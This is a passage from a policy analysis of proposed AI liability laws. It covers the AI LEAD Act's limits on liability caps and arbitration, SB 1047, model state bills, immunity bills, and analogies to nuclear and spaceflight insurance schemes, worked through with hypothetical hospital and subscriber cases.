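"Proscribes" in section 201 means "forbids", so the section should cover arbitration clauses, which forbid customers to go to court, and class-action waivers, which forbid a procedure. It should also cover a clause that requires customers to sue in San Francisco, since that rules out every other court. The word looks like a slip for "prescribes", but the sponsors repeat it in their own summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*.

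Section 201 doesn't mention indemnities, and the deployer would struggle to bring one under any of the three phrases because an indemnity doesn't limit what the developer owes the patients. This undermines another part of the bill, which requires a court to dismiss a deployer from a lawsuit if the developer is a party and can pay, unless the deployer substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The developer could then demand the same damages from the dismissed deployer under the indemnity.

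### Deployers that stand in for developers

Section 302(a) applies when victims can't successfully sue the developer, for instance because it is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. The deployer may then owe everything the developer would have owed. If the developer in the hospital case had gone bankrupt, the patients could claim their $1.5 billion from the deployer without proving that the deployer did anything wrong, though they still couldn't collect more than its $100 million.

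Under section 302(d), the deployer can then seek reimbursement from the developer, including for the deployer's legal costs. If the deployer was partly at fault, it can recover only the developer's share. This right could be valuable against a foreign developer whose assets the deployer can reach, but it is worth little against a bankrupt one. A sensible deployer would therefore check a developer's finances and insurance before building on its model.

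Section 302(d) also gives the deployer an argument against an indemnity. A deployer's promise to cover the developer's liability cancels the deployer's right to reimbursement, so the promise arguably "waives any right" under the Act. But the argument works only for a deployer held liable in its developer's place. In the ordinary hospital case, where the developer can pay, the indemnity would probably still be enforceable.

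### Who could enforce the ban

The US attorney general, a state attorney general, an individual or a class of individuals could sue over a forbidden term. A court could award damages, restitution and legal fees, or order the company to stop using the term. Only the US attorney general could seek civil penalties, and the bill sets no amount.

Businesses may not be able to sue under the Act, because the section that creates the right to sue lists only individuals and attorneys general. However, the bill's headings refer to "harm to business or consumer", and it defines a claimant as any "person", which includes companies. If courts followed the list literally, the deployer and the hospitals would have no federal claim. The deployer could still bring an ordinary state claim and ask the judge to disregard the $3 million cap, because section 201 also covers limits on liability under state law.

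### Broader bans

The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, passed in 2024, contained a broader clause. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, but the governor vetoed it that September, as BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* records. The clause, which made no exception for reasonable limits, would have voided any term that sought to "waive, preclude, or burden the enforcement of a liability" under the statute. It would also have voided terms, including indemnities, that shifted this liability to customers in exchange for access to the developer's products.

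However, the clause covered only liability for violating SB 1047, and the bill gave the attorney general the power to sue. A customer's waiver probably wouldn't have limited the state's claim even without the clause. The ban on shifting liability would have mattered more, because it would have stopped developers from passing the amounts they owed on to deployers. For a violation that caused death or property damage, the attorney general could have sought damages, punitive damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model.

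A developer can also limit its liability without a contract, by splitting itself into several companies. Under SB 1047, if a developer had done this deliberately and unreasonably to avoid paying, a court could have held the affiliated companies liable too.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) is a model state bill that would void any promise to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the Act. It would also void terms that "waive, limit, or predetermine the forum or governing law" for claims, so a developer couldn't avoid the Act by choosing Florida or Irish law, at least in the courts of the state that passed it. The drafting is risky, because a developer could argue that "waive" and "limit" refer only to the forum and governing law, and that liability caps remain valid. The institute's other model bill, described in *Holding AI Companies Accountable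 for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), is clearer. It would impose strict liability for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, and ban liability waivers, forced arbitration and indemnities.

| | Liability caps | Indemnities from deployers | Arbitration clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Void if unreasonable | Not mentioned | Void |
| SB 1047 | Void for liability under the statute | Void for liability under the statute | Arguably void, as a burden on enforcement |
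| Model product liability bill | Probably void | Void | Void, unless federal law overrides the ban |

### What a ban would be worth

In the earlier example, a developer could spend $10 million a year on safety work that cuts the yearly risk of a $2 billion accident from 1% to 0.4%. How much that work saves the developer depends on which clauses the law bans:

| Rule | Subscriber case | Hospital case, hospitals can recover | Hospital case, hospitals can't recover |
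|---|---|---|---|
| Courts enforce the caps and the indemnity | $2.9 million | $11.2 million | $8.4 million |
| Ban on caps | $12 million | $11.4 million | $8.6 million |
| Ban on caps and indemnities | $12 million | $12 million | $9.2 million |

In the subscriber case, a ban on caps makes the safety work worth doing. In the hospital case, the same ban adds only $0.2 million to the yearly saving, and a ban on indemnities adds another $0.6 million. Neither ban changes the developer's decision, which still depends on whether the hospitals can recover their losses.

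Letting the hospitals sue would add about $2.8 million, more than three times as much as both bans together. The AI LEAD Act might let them, because its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury" and so appears to set aside the economic loss rule. But the hospitals would first have to show that they can sue under a section that mentions only individuals. In this case, adding companies to that section could improve safety more than all of section 201.

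A ban on indemnities would still help the hospitals get paid, because they would no longer have to share the deployer's remaining $100 million with the developer.

The $12 million saving in the subscriber case assumes that every subscriber recovers in full. Each would need a valid claim and a practical way to bring it. If a statute voided the cap but left the class-action waiver in place, the saving could still be as little as $120,000 a year.

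### Federal arbitration law

A state can't simply ban class-action waivers in arbitration clauses. The Federal Arbitration Act lets courts refuse to enforce an arbitration agreement only on grounds that apply to any contract, such as fraud. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), customers complained that AT&T had charged them about $30 in sales tax on phones it advertised as free. California courts treated class waivers in many consumer contracts as unconscionable, because few people would sue on their own over small sums. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Act overrode California's rule.

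If a state adopted the Future of Life Institute's clause on forums, federal law would probably override its application to arbitration in the same way. The state could still ban liability caps, and an arbitrator applying its law should then ignore a $240 limit.

California has since tried a narrower rule, which DLA Piper (2026) traces to a dispute with Disney. When Disney was sued over a death linked to a restaurant at one of its parks, it invoked an arbitration clause in the terms of its streaming service, Disney+. The new rule, in force since January 2026, limits dispute-resolution terms in a consumer contract to the goods or services that the contract provides. LegiScan's *CA SB82* also voids any waiver of this protection. According to Advocate Magazine's *California targets “infinite arbitration clauses” in consumer transactions*, legislators chose to restrict the scope of arbitration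 clauses because broader attempts to limit arbitration had repeatedly failed under federal law.

Suppose a patient in the hospital case also pays $20 a month for the developer's chatbot. Under California's rule, the developer couldn't use the chatbot's terms to force the patient's injury claim into arbitration. The rule doesn't help subscribers whose own assistant caused their losses.

Congress can go further because it can change its own arbitration law. In 2022 it let people with sexual harassment or assault claims refuse arbitration even if they had agreed to it in advance. But the U.S. Supreme Court expects Congress to be clear when it restricts arbitration. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the Court enforced an arbitration clause under a consumer statute that mentioned a right to sue and voided any waiver of consumers' rights. The words "waives any right" in the AI LEAD Act therefore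 wouldn't be enough on their own. The phrase about forums and procedures is much stronger, though naming arbitration and class actions would be safer.

### Voiding a clause or punishing its use

If a statute only makes a clause void, a developer loses little by keeping it. Some customers will believe the clause and give up their claims, as Furth-Matzkin's experiments with tenants suggest. SB 1047 and the model product liability bill both have this weakness.

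Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer "may not include" a forbidden term, so publishing the term breaks the law even if the developer never enforces it. A state attorney general could ask a court to make the developer remove it. A penalty of $10 per subscriber would cost the developer $20 million. In the earlier example, a void cap saved the developer half that amount by discouraging claims, so keeping the clause would now lose it money.

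New Jersey already has a law of this kind for consumer contracts generally. It lets a consumer claim at least $100 from a business whose terms violate a clearly established right. It also forbids a business from warning that some terms may be void in some places without specifying which are void in New Jersey. The warnings in AI developers' terms could break that rule. But the state's Supreme Court held in 2018 that consumers can claim only if the term harmed them in some way, which excludes most people who never read the term.

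Penalties work better with a clear rule, because a developer can't know in advance whether a judge will find a $240 cap unreasonable. If Congress wants to punish the use of caps in consumer contracts, it should ban them outright or set the lowest cap it will accept.

### Objections to a ban

Banning the subscribers' cap would make the service slightly more expensive. The developer would spend $10 million on the safety work and expect to pay $8 million a year in compensation, or $9 per subscriber in total. With the cap, it skips the work and expects to pay $2.40 per subscriber. If it passed on the whole difference, the $240 subscription would cost $6.60 more. Subscribers would no longer bear an average uncompensated loss of $7.60, so they would be a dollar better off on average before legal costs. Those costs could easily exceed a dollar each unless subscribers could sue as a class.

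Banning the deployer's cap is harder to justify. It would add $370,000 to the developer's expected yearly liability, about 12% of the deployer's $3 million fee. The developer would probably spread that cost over all its business customers, including those with good backups and those that use the model only to write advertisements.

Small developers have a stronger complaint, because the AI LEAD Act has no size threshold. Its definition of an AI system includes software that uses statistical methods to make predictions, so it could cover a two-person company that forecasts sales for shops. A liability cap lets such a company accept a large customer without risking bankruptcy over one mistake. A court might accept the cap as reasonable, but the company would have to pay lawyers to defend it. SB 1047 and the Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill avoid much of this problem because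 they cover only models trained with enormous computing power.

The bill also treats open models harshly. Section 201 would probably stop developers from relying on the disclaimers in the MIT and Apache licences. The AI LEAD Act doesn't exempt free software, so a student who published a small model could be strictly liable for its defects and unable to disclaim that liability. A developer escapes strict liability if a deployer's substantial modification was the sole cause of the harm. But a change doesn't count as one if the developer authorised or reasonably anticipated it, and an open licence authorises most changes.

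Section 302(a) would also make deployers wary of free models. A company that downloaded a model from a foreign developer with no American presence could become liable in that developer's place. Congress could exempt non-commercial releases, as the EU does. The Future of Life Institute instead proposes making frontier developers strictly liable, for five years after release, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by their open models, including altered copies.

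Freedom of contract is a reasonable ground for allowing negotiated caps. A deployer with lawyers may prefer a cheaper service with a cap, and that choice doesn't reduce what patients can claim. Freedom of contract is a poor reason to enforce a cap against subscribers, since hardly any read the terms. A ban limited to consumer contracts would have the full effect in the subscriber case and lose only $0.2 million of yearly savings in the hospital case. Indemnities deserve less protection than negotiated caps, because the hospitals bear part of the cost of an indemnity they never agreed to.

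Bexis (2025) criticises the AI LEAD Act for relying on findings about chatbot harms when no court had yet held a chatbot company liable. But courts may take years to decide these cases, and defendants can settle first, as happened in *Garcia*.

The National Law Review raises a different concern about fairness. The bill would apply to every lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the accident happened earlier. A developer that had set its prices believing its liability cap was valid would lose the cap when it was too late to be more careful. Congress could apply the ban only to accidents that happen after the bill becomes law without weakening deterrence.

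### Bills that would limit liability

Other legislators want to reduce developers' liability. The *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), which U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced that June, would protect a developer from civil claims over errors that its AI makes while a licensed professional is using it to serve a client. The developer would have to publish the model's specifications and evaluation methods, and explain the model's known limitations to professionals. It would get no protection if it acted recklessly or caused harm wilfully.

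If a doctor used the agent to update a prescription and the agent doubled the dose, the patient couldn't sue the developer for negligence under this bill. The developer's contract with the deployer could never block that lawsuit. The immunity probably wouldn't apply if the agent corrupted hospital records overnight, when no professional was using it.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers in larger disasters. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a frontier developer would not be liable for critical harms it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI backed this bill and Anthropic backed another, SB 3261, which would make developers liable for certain injuries to children.

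If the hospital accident counted as a critical harm and the developer had only been negligent, SB 3444 would eliminate the patients' $1.5 billion in claims. That would reduce the yearly saving from the safety work by $9 million, about 40 times the effect of the deployer's cap.

One argument for immunity is that it makes companies more open. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes it as a "carrot" that governments can offer in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. This could address the concern that developers avoid testing because bad results become evidence against them. But SB 3444 let a developer qualify by publishing a protocol and report it wrote itself, so the public would have given up a lot for little in return.

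### Where the bills stand

None of these liability bills has become law. The AI LEAD Act went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and no vote on it has been reported. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists Lummis's bill as still in committee, although the start date written into the bill, 1 December 2025, has passed. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they pass first. Few AI bills become law. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list updated in August, named only one that had, on sexual images published without consent.

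Illinois's SB 3444 went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee in May 2026 (BillTrack50, 2026). The legislature instead sent the governor SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares to California's SB 53. SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028 but doesn't let victims sue.

The Trump administration has said it prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks both take this view. But existing law includes the rules under which courts enforce liability caps. In November the president's AI task force suggested easing liability to encourage companies to disclose more (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). The Fulcrum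 reports that the White House also wants Congress to avoid open-ended liability.

Some members of Congress want to make lawsuits easier. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have proposed making developers and operators liable when their agents hack other systems. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. In the hospital case, the Act would do more for safety than a ban on caps if it let the hospitals recover their financial losses.

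### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could require developers to carry insurance, but insurers have become reluctant to cover AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government interventions to build a market for AI insurance. Until that market exists, a strict insurance requirement could effectively ban the sale of AI.

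Compulsory insurance wouldn't replace a ban on caps either. A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes, so if the $240 cap were enforceable, the insurer would base its premium on a $480 million loss. Even if the insurer could observe the safety work, that work would cut the premium by only $2.9 million a year.

### Nuclear power

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines compulsory insurance with a limit on liability that Congress sets. American nuclear plants must generally carry $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. They owe nothing beyond that, though Congress has promised to consider further compensation. To protect victims, operators must also waive certain defences after a sufficiently serious release of radiation, including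 that they weren't at fault.

A similar scheme for AI could pay the patients without making them prove carelessness. But sharing the losses would weaken each developer's incentive to prevent them. If five developers split a $2 billion loss equally, the one that caused it would pay $400 million. The safety work would then save that developer $2.4 million a year, even less than under the subscribers' cap.

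The other four developers would save $9.6 million between them, so they would have good reason to insist on the work. Nuclear operators responded to the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 by founding an institute that inspects their plants and compares their safety practices. AI developers might resist inspections that could reveal their training methods to competitors.

### Spaceflight

Federal law requires a licensed rocket launch company, its customers and their contractors to waive claims against each other and bear their own losses, so a satellite's owner normally can't sue if the rocket explodes. The launch company must also insure against harm to third parties. The Federal Aviation Administration sets the amount, up to $500 million, by estimating the largest loss that is reasonably likely. The government can pay claims above the insured amount, up to a limit, if Congress provides the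 money.

The hospital case fits this arrangement fairly well. The deployer would bear its own $40 million loss, and insurance would cover at least part of the patients' $1.5 billion in losses. The hospitals would probably have to waive their claims too, because each company passes the waiver on to the businesses it works with. But for harm to strangers, the regulator considers accidents with odds as low as one in ten million, and nobody can estimate the risks of an AI agent that precisely.

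The subscribers would be worse off than under the developer's existing terms, because a mandatory waiver would take away even the $240. Satellite owners know that rockets explode and can insure their payloads, but few subscribers would think to insure themselves against harm caused by their assistant.
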